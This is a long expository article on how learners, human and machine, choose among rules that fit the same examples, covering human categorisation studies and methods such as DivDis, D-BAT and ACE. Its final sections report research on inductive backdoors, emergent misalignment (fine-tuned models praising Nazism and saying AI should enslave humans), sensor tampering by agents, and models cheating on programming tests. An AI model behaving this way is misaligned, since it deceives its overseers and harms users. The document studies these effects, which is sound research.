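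The size principle identifies the best rule from a few examples only when that rule is much smaller than its competitors. For the examples 16, 23, 19 and 20, the range from 16 to 23 contains eight numbers and the range from 15 to 24 contains ten, so the four examples favour the smaller range by a factor of only (10/8)⁴, or about 2.4. In a related task with two continuous features, people needed about 50 examples to converge on the smallest fitting rule.

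A neural network, by contrast, ends training with one set of weights. A deep ensemble partly approximates the Bayesian average, but it weights each rule by how often training produces it.

### Where the examples come from

The calculation changes if the examples were not drawn from the concept. Suppose someone picks numbers from 1 to 100 at random and asks the program about each one. Under either rule, the program would certainly answer "yes" to 16, so the likelihood ratio is 1, and it stays 1 after 8, 2 and 64. With equal priors and no other rules, the learner would give 6 a probability of 50%. Psychologists call this *weak sampling*, and drawing examples from the concept *strong sampling*. An advantage of weak sampling is that it also turns up numbers the program rejects. A single "no" to 6 would eliminate "even numbers".

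Suppose a learner sees only pictures labelled "cow", all on grass, and the four combinations of animal and ground are equally common in the world. "Animal" and "background" each include two of the four combinations, so the size principle favours neither. "Both" includes only cows on grass, so under strong sampling each picture doubles the odds of "both" against "animal", and ten pictures multiply them by 1,024. If the photographer went where cows usually stand, the lack of cows on sand is not evidence for "both". People avoid making grass part of the concept mainly because they already know that an animal doesn't change species when it walks onto sand.

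People can respond to how the examples were chosen. In *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, Fernbach (2006) found that people followed the size principle more often when strong sampling was explicit than when sampling was weak or unspecified, but not consistently.

Ransom, Hendrickson and colleagues (2018), in *Representational and sampling assumptions drive individual differences in single category generalisation*, looked at individuals as well as averages. They showed people rectangles called "Wuggams", each containing a short vertical line. Only the line's position varied, from 21% to 43% of the way across in the examples. People then judged new rectangles with lines anywhere from 5% to 95% of the way across. In the main experiment, 404 people made these judgements after seeing four examples and again after seeing eight more. One group heard that a helpful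 teacher had chosen the eight. The other group opened boxes at random, some of which were stuck.

Only the group with the teacher accepted a narrower range the second time. In an earlier version with 603 people, both groups narrowed their answers. The instructions in that version gave people little reason to think that a box could hold anything but a Wuggam, so the sampling may not have seemed random.

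People learned different rules from the same examples. Some accepted lines within a range around the examples. Others accepted everything to the left of a single boundary, and some accepted only lines that closely matched an example. The range rule and the boundary rule agree on lines at 30% and 90% but disagree at 5%. People's descriptions of their strategies largely matched the patterns in their answers.

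After the extra examples, 174 of the 404 people switched from one kind of rule to another. Most of the narrowing came from people in the teacher group who switched. An average over many people can therefore look like one learner gradually narrowing a rule when some people have replaced their rules.

### Stored examples instead of rules

Some psychologists doubt that people weigh rules at all. In Medin and Schaffer's *Context Theory of Classification Learning* (1978), people store the examples and compare new items with them. The probability that someone calls a new item a cow is its total similarity to the stored cows divided by its total similarity to all stored examples. The similarity between two items is the product of one factor per feature, and each factor is 1 if the feature matches and smaller if it doesn't.

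A cow on sand differs from a stored cow on grass only in the ground, and from a stored camel on sand only in the animal. If a mismatch in the ground multiplies similarity by *s* and a mismatch in the animal multiplies it by *t*, the probability of "cow" is *s*/(*s* + *t*). Someone who attends mainly to the animal might have *s* = 0.9 and *t* = 0.1, which gives 90%. Someone who attends mainly to the ground might have the reverse, which gives 10%. Storing a hundred copies of each example changes neither figure. The data are therefore just as ambiguous for a learner without explicit rules, and what it attends to determines its answer.

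Hendrickson, Perfors and colleagues (2019) point out in *Sample size, number of categories and sampling assumptions* that the two accounts make opposite predictions about what happens as one class gains examples. Models of the first kind predict that people become more likely to assign a new item to that class, and models like Tenenbaum's predict that they become less likely.

### Cups, bookends and seaweed

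People who learned a word from different examples can use it for years without noticing that their rules for applying it differ. In the early 1970s, the linguist William Labov studied how people name containers of different widths and depths. They agreed on typical cups but disagreed more about shapes between a cup and a bowl.

Labov turned this into a definition of "cup" that contains a probability. Let *r* be how far the ratio of width to depth is from its typical value of 1. Up to a limit *b*, everyone says "cup". Beyond a second limit *c*, nobody does. Between the limits, the probability of "cup" is

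(*c* − *r*) / (*c* − *b*)

Features such as a handle or use for hot drinks raise *b*. With made-up limits of *b* = 0.2 and *c* = 1, a container 1.6 times as wide as it is deep has a probability of 0.4/0.8, or 50%. If a handle raises *b* to 0.5, the probability rises to 80%.

A 50% split could mean that half the people have a stricter rule, or that each person is unsure. McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, separated these possibilities by having 30 students decide twice, in separate sessions, whether each of 540 items belonged to a category. Another 24 students rated how typical the items were.

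The students agreed with one another, and with their own earlier answers, that a chair is furniture and a cucumber is not. They disagreed with one another about items of intermediate typicality, such as bookends, and often changed their own answers about them. In one category, only 2% or 3% of answers differed from the majority for items with a typicality above 9 out of 10, but 47% did for an item at 8.04 and for another at 6.92. People were still more consistent with themselves than with one another, so uncertainty near a shared boundary explains only part of the disagreement.

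Hampton reanalysed these data in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories* and found that the chance of a "yes" mostly followed a single threshold curve as typicality rose. He traced some of the deviations to unfamiliar items and to associations unrelated to category membership, so not every disagreement reflects a difference between concepts. The textbook chapter *Nature of Categories* describes other work by Hampton in which people narrowly accepted seaweed as a vegetable and narrowly rejected tomatoes.

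### How many versions of "finch"

In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (2023), Marti, Wu and colleagues tried to count how many versions of the same concept people use. They recruited 1,799 people and asked half about animals and half about American politicians. Each person was given one target, such as "finch", and answered 36 questions like "Which is more similar to a finch, a whale or a penguin?" Every question came up twice, and people gave the same answer both times in 88% of cases.

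The researchers then grouped people with similar answers, using a method that keeps the number of groups small but adds one when the answers differ by more than this inconsistency can explain. They found 5 to 13 versions of each animal concept and 9 to 19 for each politician.

To estimate how many versions their sample had missed, they borrowed a method that ecologists use to count unseen species. If many versions turn up in only one person, there are probably many more that turned up in nobody. In its basic form, the estimate is

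*S* + ((*n* − 1)/*n*) × *f*₁² / (2*f*₂)

where *S* is the number of versions found among *n* people, *f*₁ is the number held by exactly one person and *f*₂ the number held by exactly two. For example, suppose 100 people have eight versions, four of them held by one person each and two held by two people each. The estimate is 8 + 0.99 × 16/4, or about 12. Marti and colleagues used a refined form of this and concluded that at least ten to thirty versions exist even for common nouns.

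In a second experiment, 1,000 other people answered yes-or-no questions about features, and their answers showed 6 to 11 versions of each animal concept. Most people agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but they disagreed about whether seals are graceful.

These numbers probably overstate how often people would label pictures differently. Two people can disagree about whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin and still pick out the same birds as finches. Marti and colleagues also report that people agreed 50% of the time on average, ranging from 33% to 62% across concepts, and infer that two people are as likely to disagree as to agree. The lower values cannot be plain agreement rates, because with only two possible answers, two randomly chosen people agree at least half the time on average. However, the study did not concentrate on unusual cases, and the researchers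 expect that a study that did might find more variety.

The finding about awareness does not depend on the count. People also guessed how many others out of 100 would give their answer, and they said about two thirds almost regardless of the true number, even when hardly anyone agreed with them. An annotator labelling an unusual case is therefore unlikely to flag it as a matter of opinion.

### Whether an unusual case has a right answer

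Even a very atypical item can have a right answer. Nearly everyone who labelled the training pictures would call the cow on the beach a cow, so a classifier that answers "camel" is wrong. A whale is a less typical mammal than a cow, but biologists' definition includes it. In the rearrest data, the right answer for each person is whether the police rearrest them.

The item that split McCloskey and Glucksberg's students 53 to 47 has no correct answer. A majority vote of three random people would give the more common answer only about 54% of the time, and two such panels would disagree about half the time. More labels would measure the 53% more precisely without showing that either answer is correct. This differs from ordinary label noise, where a true label exists and extra votes help to recover it. Two classifiers that disagree about this item may both be as good as possible. A useful output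 would be a probability near 53%.

Asking each person twice helps show why people disagree about an item, much as comparing individual runs does for classifiers. If people change their own answers, the item is probably a borderline case of a concept they share. If each person's answer is stable but people differ, they are probably using different rules, like the range and boundary rules for Wuggams or the different meanings of "happiness" held by Alexander's two people. Averaging their votes then mixes two concepts and may produce a set of labels that neither group would fully accept.

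Two annotators with different rules can label a training set of typical cases identically, so a classifier cannot learn from those labels which annotator to follow. The developer has to either find a case the annotators label differently and decide whose answer to use, or ask someone to choose between the rules directly.

The correct label sometimes depends on what it will be used for. In 1893 the US Supreme Court ruled that tomatoes were vegetables for tax purposes, because the law should follow the ordinary meaning of words rather than the botanical one. A classifier built for customs officers should therefore label a tomato differently from one built for botanists.

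## Searching for the other rules and asking which was meant

People who labeled the examples can usually say, if asked, which of two rules they meant, but nobody has a list of the rules that fit. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, call it an *inductive ambiguity* when the examples fit more than one rule. They want a learner to notice these ambiguities and ask the user which rule was meant.

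A common way to reduce labelling is to ask the user about inputs near the classifier's current decision boundary, where it is least sure, but this can refine a wrong rule without exposing it. Suppose that every training picture with a tank is bright, every picture without one is dark, and the learner has picked up "bright". On a brightness scale from 0 to 10, the tank pictures score 8 or more and the others 2 or less, so the learner needs to place its threshold between 2 and 8. It generates a grey blur at 5 and shows it to the user, who answers "no tank". It gets the same answer at 6.5 and 7.25, which narrows the threshold to between 7.25 and 8. All three answers are correct, but the learner is still classifying by brightness. A dark picture of a tank would expose the mistake, but it lies far from the boundary of "bright", so the learner has no reason to ask about it unless "tank" is already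 one of its candidate rules.

### Training two heads to differ

Lee and colleagues propose Diversify and Disambiguate (DivDis), a method for finding the candidate rules and then choosing among them. Besides the labelled examples, it needs a batch of unlabelled inputs from the setting where the classifier will be used.

1. One neural network turns each picture into a list of features. Several small classifiers, called heads, each give their own answer based on those features. The default is two heads.
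2. Each head learns the labelled examples in the usual way, so all of them end up with rules that fit.
3. On the unlabelled pictures, a penalty pushes down the mutual information between the heads' answers, which measures how much one answer reveals about the other.
4. An optional second penalty keeps each head's overall share of "cow" answers on the unlabelled pictures close to an expected value, such as the share in the labelled data.
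5. The developer ranks the unlabelled pictures by how far apart the heads' answers are, labels the few at the top, and keeps the head that gets most of them right.

A training step takes roughly twice the time and memory of an ordinary one, because the network processes a labelled and an unlabelled batch.

The mutual information of two heads is the sum, over every pair of answers *i* and *j*, of

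*p*(*i*, *j*) × log₂ [ *p*(*i*, *j*) / (*p*(*i*) × *p*(*j*)) ]

where *p*(*i*, *j*) is how often the first head answers *i* while the second answers *j*. It is zero when the two answers are statistically independent.

It may seem simpler to reward the heads for giving opposite answers. But a head that always answers the opposite of another one relies on the same feature with the labels swapped. Mutual information is as high for exact opposites as for exact copies, since one answer gives away the other in both cases. Here are the values for some pairs of rules from the cow example, if the unlabelled pictures contain all four combinations of animal and ground in equal numbers:

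| First head | Second head | Pictures with different answers | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | Animal | 0% | 1 |
| Animal | Reverse of animal | 100% | 1 |
| Animal | Both | 25% | 0.31 |
| Both | Either | 50% | 0.12 |
| Animal | Background | 50% | 0 |

Of the pairs that fit the labelled pictures, only "animal" and "background" reach zero. A head that answers "camel" to every unlabelled picture would also reach zero, because a constant answer gives no information about the other head's answer. The second penalty is meant to prevent this.

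### What four labels bought

Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on Waterbirds, a set of pictures of land birds and water birds on land or water backgrounds. They kept only the training pictures in which bird and background matched, so a classifier could use either one. They scored each method by its lowest accuracy across the four combinations of bird and background. DivDis reached 82.4%, while an ordinary ensemble of two networks reached 34.8%. Using labels to pick the better of the two networks raised this only to 36.0%, as would be expected if both had learned the background.

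They also compared DivDis with two ways of training on extra labelled pictures from the new setting. One adds the pictures to the training set, and the other uses them to retrain only the network's last layer. DivDis with 4 labels did better than either method with 128 labels. The comparison slightly favors DivDis, because only DivDis had also learned from the unlabelled pictures.

On the pictures that pair a digit with a vehicle, where ordinary training performs at chance, DivDis scored over 75%, and one well-chosen label was enough to find the better head. A developer who knows that the labels are about vehicles can choose a head even without that extra label, by looking at heat maps of the regions each head relied on. In the maps Lee and colleagues drew for one training picture, one head's map highlighted the digit and the other's highlighted the vehicle.

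Results on more realistic data were mixed. DivDis scored 90.4% at recognising tumours in tissue images from a hospital absent from the labelled data, against 86.7% for the best of five other methods that use unlabelled images. On a standard set of celebrity faces, its accuracy on the worst-performing group was only 55.0%. An earlier method reached 81.1% on that measure when tuned with group labels and 40.6% without them.

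### The mix of unlabelled pictures

At about the same time, Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, proposed D-BAT, which does reward opposition. It trains one model normally, then a second to fit the same labels while contradicting the first on unlabelled inputs. If the models give "cow" probabilities *p* and *q*, the penalty is −log(*p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q*), which is 3.9 when both are 99% sure of "cow" and 0.02 when they are 99% sure of opposite answers. On digits whose colour always matched the label in training, accuracy on randomly coloured digits rose from 12.3% to 90.2%. For the digit-and-vehicle pictures it rose from 50.0% to 73.3%, but only to 58.0% when the unlabelled pictures showed other things, such as frogs and cats, in place of cars and trucks. *Agree to Disagree* proves, for a simple case with two features, that the second model will use the feature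 the first ignored if the unlabelled inputs contain the feature combinations missing from training.

Training a second model to disagree with the first on unlabelled pictures works if every one of those pictures shows a cow on a beach or a camel on grass. The first model goes by background, so the opposite of its answer is always the correct animal. If the unlabelled pictures also include ordinary cows on grass, the training pushes the second model to call them camels, although it has learned from nearly identical labelled pictures that they are cows. It can fit both sets of pictures by finding some incidental difference between them, such as the camera, and reversing its answers whenever that difference appears. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge this risk, which they describe as an additional shortcut.

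DivDis has a similar weakness. If only one unlabelled picture in ten shows a cow on a beach or a camel on grass, the "animal" and "background" rules have a mutual information of 0.53 bits. To reduce this to zero, the heads would have to disagree on half of all the pictures, including 40 of every 90 ordinary ones, so the penalty conflicts with fitting the labels.

Benoit, Jiang and colleagues tested both methods in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023). None of them had worked on either method, although most were at EPFL, the Swiss institute where D-BAT originated. To study the search for rules on its own, they assumed that the developer always picks the best model found. They first analysed linear classifiers on data with two features, where the first model has learned the misleading feature.

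| Unlabelled data | D-BAT's second rule | Second rule of a sequential DivDis |
|---|---|---|
| The two rules always conflict | the intended rule | halfway between the two rules |
| The two rules conflict half the time | the reverse of the first rule | the intended rule |

Each method is exactly right under one condition and wrong under the other. The same pattern appeared with neural networks on the digit-and-vehicle pictures, where accuracy was up to 30 percentage points lower at mixes other than the best one. Neither adjusting the strength of the penalty nor training more models made up for the loss.

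The choice of network also affects the results. Benoit and colleagues ran the methods with a range of architectures and pretraining methods on Waterbirds and on photographs of household objects. The best network beat the second best by 10 to 20 points, but no network was best on both data sets. The network with the highest ImageNet score did badly throughout, so a developer can't rely on an ordinary benchmark to choose one.

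The effects of the network and the unlabelled data also depend on each other. Benoit and colleagues built a training set that three rules fitted perfectly: the intended rule, the rule a plain network learns by default, and the rule that ResNet-18, an image-recognition network, learns by default. They then ran D-BAT with each network on two unlabelled sets, changing nothing else. On the first set, the plain network scored 89% and ResNet-18 scored 57%. On the second, the plain network scored 55% and ResNet-18 scored 77%. D-BAT starts from the rule the network learns by default, so it finds the intended rule only if that default rule is almost always wrong on the unlabelled data.

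### HappyFaces and the coin at the end of the level

Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman, two of the three researchers who re-enacted the tank story, pursue the same aim at a company called Aligned AI. They call the problem *concept extrapolation*. A learner should work out the ways a concept learned in a narrow setting could extend to a new one, and only then settle on one of them.

The company released a benchmark called HappyFaces for the first step. In the labelled pictures, smiling faces have the word "HAPPY" written across them, and other faces have the word "SAD". The unlabelled pictures also include smiling faces marked "SAD" and unsmiling ones marked "HAPPY". An algorithm must produce two classifiers, one for the expression and one for the word, without being told which of these combinations each unlabelled picture shows. The *mix rate* is the share of unlabelled pictures in which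 face and word conflict, and a good algorithm should succeed when this rate is low.

The score is the average accuracy of the two classifiers on a balanced test. The baseline is 75%, because two copies of a word-reading classifier would get every word right and half of the expressions. At the release, Aligned AI reported 92.5% for its own method at a mix rate of 10%. The benchmark may be easier than the problem it represents, because most real collections don't divide as neatly as these pictures. A program could sort the pictures into four clusters, match two of them to the labelled pictures, and work out both classifiers.

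*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) uses a game rather than pictures. In the simple platform game of the same name, a program controls a character that crosses a level full of monsters and lava and earns a reward for reaching a coin. The coin was always at the far right in the 100,000 training levels, so "get the coin" and "get to the right-hand end" earned the same reward. The researchers then tested the trained program on 50,000 levels with the coin in a random place.

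Their Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation, or ACE, first explored 50 of the new levels without receiving any reward and saved images from the first 50 time steps of each. It compared these images with the rewarded and unrewarded moments from training to produce two candidate reward functions, one for each reading of the goal. A person could then choose the right candidate by comparing two images, one that scored highly under each. The character then practised for 100,000 steps on the new levels, using the chosen function in place of the real reward. A "prudent" version used the average of both candidates instead of asking a person to choose.

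| Player | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random mix of moving and jumping right | 55.5% |
| Ordinary training | 59.1% |
| ACE, pursuing both goals | 65.4% |
| ACE, after one answer from a person | 71.7% |

The first two rows show that the coin's position had little effect on the ordinary character's behavior. In one level, the ordinary character reached the right-hand wall and jumped against it indefinitely with the coin visible behind it, while the ACE character went back for the coin.

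It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from the question. The ordinary character had no practice on the new levels, and the experiment included no character trained on those levels with the true reward. ACE missed more than a quarter of the coins, and without that comparison, the cause could be either a flawed reward function or clumsy play. Armstrong and colleagues described ACE as proprietary and did not explain how it arrived at its two candidates.

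### Disagreeing only where the heads already disagree

Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) published the algorithm in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*. Like DivDis, it has two heads, but it encourages them to disagree on only a selected part of the unlabelled data.

1. Both heads learn the labelled examples.
2. The user sets a lower bound on the mix rate, such as 10%.
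3. For every unlabelled picture in a batch, the program multiplies the heads' probabilities to get the chance that the first head says "camel" while the second says "cow", and the chance of the reverse. Suppose the heads give a beach cow "cow" probabilities of 30% and 60%. The two chances are 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 and 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12.
4. In a batch of 200 pictures with a bound of 10%, it takes the ten pictures with the highest chance of the first kind and the ten with the highest chance of the second.
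5. It trains the heads on those twenty pictures as though their opposite answers were correct. The other 180 pictures exert no pull.

The heads start almost alike, and the procedure amplifies the small differences between them. The bound rises gradually from zero, so the procedure first selects the pictures on which the heads already differ most.

If the bound is no higher than the true mix rate, "animal" and "background" can reach the lowest possible loss, because all the selected pictures can be real conflicts. If the bound is too high, the selection must include ordinary pictures, and the loss pushes the heads to mislabel them, as in D-BAT. Daniels and colleagues prove this and show that under DivDis and D-BAT the two rules can reach the lowest loss only for particular mixes, typically 50% for DivDis and 100% for D-BAT.

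Daniels and colleagues tested the three methods on six data sets at five mix rates from 10% to 100%. ACE with a bound of 10% did best when the true rate was 10%, but its lead disappeared as the rate rose. ACE with a bound of 50% did best from 50% upwards and poorly below that. ACE therefore still depends on the mix, but through a setting the user controls, which is an improvement only if the user has some idea of the true rate. They suggest running ACE with several bounds and keeping the highest one that doesn't noticeably raise the loss on held-out data. This gave a strong signal on artificial pictures and a moderate one on real ones, but they chose the cut-off for "noticeably" knowing the true mix rates and test scores.

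The original Waterbirds, in which a few training pictures break the correlation, gave these accuracies (in percent):

| Method | Bird | Background | Worst combination of bird and background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.7 | 63.1 | 51.1 |
| D-BAT | 60.2 | 68.7 | 33.1 |
| DivDis | 91.0 | 72.9 | 67.7 |
| ACE, bound 10% | 88.9 | 74.0 | 53.9 |
| ACE, bound 50% | 92.8 | 90.7 | 70.9 |

ACE's lead over DivDis in recognising birds is smaller than the variation between DivDis's own runs. ACE separated the second rule, the background, much more cleanly, which would matter to a user who turned out to want that rule. Daniels and colleagues used the test labels to match each head to the right concept, so these scores assume somebody has already done this matching.

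They also tried ACE on a problem from AI safety. An AI agent carries out a task, sensors report whether it succeeded, and the agent may have tampered with the sensors. In the trusted examples, the outcome is good exactly when the sensors report that it is. On data where about 10% of the apparent successes were fake, ACE came within one point of the best existing detector on one data set. On the other, it beat the simpler methods but not the best detector. That detector relies on having several separate sensors, while ACE needs only one overall reading, so ACE might help where an agent's tampering leaves no inconsistencies between sensors.

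### Too few rules, or the wrong ones

All these methods return a small number of rules, and the intended one may not be among them. Benoit and colleagues prove that for *n* unlabelled inputs and two classes, there can be 2*n* − 1 rules such that any two disagree on at least half of the inputs and none is right on more than half.

The smallest case in the cow example has *n* = 2, with one cow on a beach and one camel on grass. "Background" gets both wrong, "both" gets only the camel right, and "either" gets only the cow right. Each pair of these three rules differs on at least one of the two pictures, so a search that returned them would satisfy every diversity requirement and still miss "animal". The network's own bias toward certain features must therefore be what makes the search succeed in practice, which explains why the choice of network matters so much.

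Experiments with more than two rules have given mixed results. Benoit and colleagues raised the number of models from two to five, using the second-best network for each method, and found no meaningful improvement. DivDis got worse with 64 heads. Teney and colleagues argue that two models are too few for their collage pictures, which each contain four signals that predict the label, and they suspect that many photographs contain far more than two. The results are compatible, since Waterbirds was built around one pair of competing features. For a data set nobody designed, the number of competing rules is unknown. Each added head also more than doubles the number of ways that heads with yes-or-no answers can disagree, from two ways with two heads to 14 with four and 1,022 with ten. If ACE spreads a 10% bound evenly over 14 kinds of disagreement, each kind gets only about 0.7% of the pictures.

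Two rules can differ and still give the same answer to every natural picture. Teney and colleagues compare models by their *input gradients*, which measure how much a slight change to each pixel would change the answer. They train the models to have gradients at right angles to one another, so that each model responds to different changes in the picture. The number of models that can satisfy this grows exponentially with the number of pixels, but most of them are useless. Two of them might differ only in how they respond to changes that never happen in real photographs, such as a few isolated pixels turning white. Teney and colleagues therefore use unlabelled photographs to learn which changes are realistic, and penalise sensitivity to any others.

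Even then, a rule may not match any idea a person has. In one example, three models answer "yes" when asked whether a man in a photograph is wearing glasses, but each relies on different parts of the picture. Teney and colleagues say that people may be unable to understand such readings of a task. Daniels and colleagues report a related limitation, that heads may learn to disagree based on irrelevant features as long as they still fit the labelled data. This is a good reason to ask people to label particular pictures instead of asking them to choose between rules, since they can say whether the animal on the beach is a cow without knowing what either head responds to.

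The unlabelled data must also contain cases that the training data doesn't cover. If every unlabelled cow stands on grass, the rules "animal" and "background" agree on every picture, and no method here can distinguish them. Generated pictures might supply the missing cases, as *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles* proposes, because an image generator trained on correlated features can sometimes produce new combinations of them.

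### What a disambiguating example costs

Developers can also skip the search and collect the missing examples. The number of pictures they must label depends on how they find them. Suppose one picture in 1,000 from the new setting shows a cow on sand or a camel on grass. Developers who label pictures at random need about 3,000 labels for a 95% chance of including at least one. If they know that cows on sand are missing, they can photograph one at a beach instead. If they have two heads that already disagree about such pictures, they can sort the unlabeled pictures by disagreement and label the top ones first.

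The number of labels needed depends less on how many rules there are than on how evenly each input divides them. At best, each yes-or-no label eliminates half of the remaining rules, so two labels can decide among four rules and ten among a thousand. In the worst case, each input separates only one rule from the rest, and deciding among a thousand rules takes 999 labels.

These counts assume that the intended rule is never wrong. Real heads make mistakes, and the labels used to choose between them have to outvote those mistakes. When two heads disagree and there are only two classes, exactly one is right. Suppose the better head is right on 80% of these pictures:

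| Labels on pictures where the heads disagree | Chance of choosing the better head |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 5 | 94% |
| 15 | 99.6% |

This fits Lee and colleagues' default of 16 labels. If the labels went to random pictures instead, and the heads disagreed on one picture in ten, getting 15 useful labels would take about 150.

Retraining the classifier usually takes more new examples than choosing between heads that are already trained. In the experiment with 4 and 128 labels, the extra pictures were added to a much larger set that still fitted the background rule. Similarly, in the tests by Warstadt and colleagues, ten disambiguating sentences in 10,000 were too few for most of the language models.

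Adding such examples can also reduce accuracy on ordinary ones. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned two models that answer questions about pictures, and varied the share of training pictures in which a familiar correlation was misleading. As the share rose, both models became more accurate on pictures with types of misleading correlation they had not trained on, but less accurate on ordinary pictures, probably because the shortcuts had been helping there. A developer who collects counterexamples therefore needs to measure accuracy on both kinds of example and decide how much of one to give up for the other.

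A few well-chosen examples can eliminate many rules. Suppose pictures vary in ten yes-or-no features, one of which is the animal, and the other nine always match the animal in training. A single cow whose other nine features are all typical of camels eliminates every rule that ignores the animal, because such a rule can't tell this cow from a training camel. Rules that combine the animal with other features can survive, and there are 1,024 possible combinations of feature values to test. The developer also has to think of the nine features in advance. Few developers would list the colour of the top-left pixel, so a picture with a yellow pixel there is more likely to come from a large unlabelled collection than to be chosen deliberately.

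## Language models fine-tuned on ambiguous examples

A language model writes text instead of choosing from a few labels, so the rule it learns covers how it answers any prompt. Fine-tuning examples include only a few kinds of prompt, and such a narrow set usually fits both "do this when asked this kind of question" and "be the kind of speaker who does this". The two rules agree on the training questions and can differ on everything else. Which rule the model learns matters more here than it did for the film reviews that Si and colleagues put in GPT-3's prompts, because fine-tuning changes the weights and so affects later conversations on any subject.

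### Old names for birds

In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 208 examples in three passes. In each example, the user asked for the name of a bird species, and the answer was a nineteenth-century name that people no longer use. The fine-tuned model answered unrelated questions as if it were still the nineteenth century. It gave the number of American states as 38, which was correct from 1876 to 1889, and cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention.

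| Fitting rule | Name a bird species (in training) | How many states does the US have? | Name a major recent invention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old names for birds only | old name | 50 | a modern one |
| Nineteenth-century speaker | old name | 38 | the telegraph |

Two similar data sets had comparable effects. One used the German names of formerly German cities now in Poland or Czechia, and the model behaved as if it were in Germany between the 1920s and the 1940s. The other taught the model to name only Israeli dishes when asked for a dish, which led to partisan pro-Israel answers to political questions. For the second model, the researchers also examined internal activity with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits the activity into features, many of which people can interpret. Features related to Israel in general had become stronger, but features related to Israeli food had not, so the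 training had changed something broader than how the model represents Israeli food.

Another data set consisted of 90 biographical questions with answers that match Adolf Hitler's life, such as a liking for Wagner. Each answer is harmless and fits many people, but together the answers point to Hitler. Models fine-tuned on them took on his persona and gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. When the researchers gave the 90 examples a distinctive format and mixed them with about 3,000 ordinary ones, the model behaved normally unless a prompt used that format. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model fine-tuned on the same data answered "Hitler" 31% of the time when asked for its name in the distinctive format.

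Whether a model learns the broader rule can depend on the random seed. Betley, Cocola and colleagues trained models on a numbered series of triggers, each paired with the manner of one US president, and left some presidents out of the training data. The models worked out the series with some seeds but not others. In the successful runs, accuracy on the missing presidents jumped from chance to perfect during the second pass through the data, with no matching change in the training loss.

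Betley, Cocola and colleagues repeated some of their experiments on open models, so the effects are not a quirk of GPT-4.1.

### Why the broad rule can win

Betley, Cocola and colleagues explain the bird result in the same Bayesian terms, prior and likelihood, that Tenenbaum used for the number game.

1. A modern assistant almost never uses an obsolete bird name. If it did so one time in a hundred, the chance of 208 such answers in a row would be one in 10⁴¹⁶, so training has to move the model away from its usual behaviour.
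2. A nineteenth-century speaker would use these names as a matter of course, which makes the examples far more probable.
3. A speaker who is nineteenth-century about birds and modern about everything else gives the examples exactly the same probability. The ratio between the two rules is 1, and it stays at 1 however many bird names the data contain.
4. The prior therefore decides between them.

The size principle doesn't favor the narrow rule here. Fine-tuning trains a model to predict the answer to a given question, so a rule doesn't fit the examples any better by covering fewer questions.

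There are reasons to expect the prior to favour the broad rule. GPT-4.1 learned from many texts by nineteenth-century writers and probably from none by someone who writes as if in the past only when naming birds. The fine-tuning was also brief and used LoRA, which allows only restricted changes to the weights, so the model could use only roughly the concepts it already had. In related work on harmful medical advice, Turner and colleagues found that a model needed larger weight changes to learn the narrow behaviour than to learn the broad one equally well. Nobody had run that test on the bird names when Betley, Cocola and colleagues offered their explanation, which they describe as post hoc.

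### Insecure code and emergent misalignment

The best-known case of this kind is *emergent misalignment*, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had a security hole and no comment or warning. On new requests, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time.

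The researchers then asked the fine-tuned model eight open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. They filtered out incoherent answers and used a second language model to score the harm in the rest. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including praise for Nazi ideology and the claim that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers. The rate after fine-tuning was about 50% for GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

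They also trained control models, none of which showed similar broad misalignment:

- One group learned from the same requests answered with secure code.
- Another learned from the same insecure code, but the user had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class.
- A third learned to comply with harmful requests. These models complied, whereas the models trained on insecure code usually still refused.

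The control with a stated purpose is the most informative because its answers contain the same insecure code. A helpful assistant would write such code for a teacher who asked for it, so those examples fit the model's existing character. Adding a security hole to a stranger's program without mentioning it fits that character less well. Betley, Warncke and colleagues conclude that the apparent intention behind the answers matters as well as their content.

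A base model, which has had no training as an assistant, also became misaligned, so the effect does not depend on earlier safety training. There is also no obvious point at which to stop training before the misalignment appears. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules to steer training towards a different solution, but found no strong runs that fitted the narrow data equally well and were better aligned elsewhere. The narrow rule fits the data, but ordinary training does not seem to reach it easily.

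### What decides how far a behaviour spreads

Developers often place a fixed instruction, such as to play a certain character, in front of every training example. The examples then leave open whether the trained behaviour is specific to that context or general. To study this, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, trained 120 models, combining two open models, 15 such contexts and four behaviours: mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, flattering the user, and passing visible programming tests by cheating.

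They define narrowness as the rate of the behaviour in its training context minus its average rate in other contexts. A model that mentions goblins in 90% of answers in the training context and 20% elsewhere has a narrowness of 70 percentage points. Before fine-tuning, they also measured how much each context changed the model's internal activity compared with giving it no instruction, a condition that elicits what they call the default persona.

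Behaviour was narrower when it was learned in a context further from the default persona. The correlation between distance and narrowness averaged 0.72 for one model and 0.59 for the other, so distance accounts for about half of the variation in the first and a third in the second. The abstract has this relationship backwards, with narrowness rising with similarity. Zhao and colleagues suggest that all contexts share the default persona, so a change to it affects behaviour in every context, while a change to a remote character affects only that character.

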